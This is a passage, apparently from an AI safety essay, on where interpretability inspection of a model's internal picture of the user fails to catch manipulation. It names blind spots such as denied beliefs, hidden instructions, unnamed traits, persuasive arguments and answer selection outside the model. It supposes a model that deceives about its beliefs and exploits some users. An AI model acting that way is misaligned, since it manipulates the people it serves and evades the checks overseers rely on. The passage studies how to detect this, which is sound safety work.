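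### Which gaps better tools could close

Better tools could help when the activations contain the information but the inspector fails to recover it. These cases include denied beliefs about the user, hidden instructions, oracles that output "No" by default, and readings taken from the wrong tokens. Better tools would only partly help with unnamed traits. A tool might find the direction that separates favoured users from exploited ones, but people would still have to work out what that direction represents, and they might fail if the system is much more perceptive than they are.

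Inspecting the user model can't detect the other kinds of influence, because they don't come from it. An argument that works on nearly everyone will probably work on Ruth even if the model has no information about her. Detecting that influence takes someone who knows the subject well enough to notice what the argument leaves out. If a separate program picks among finished answers, its choice doesn't change the activations that produced them, so detecting it requires access to the rest of the product.
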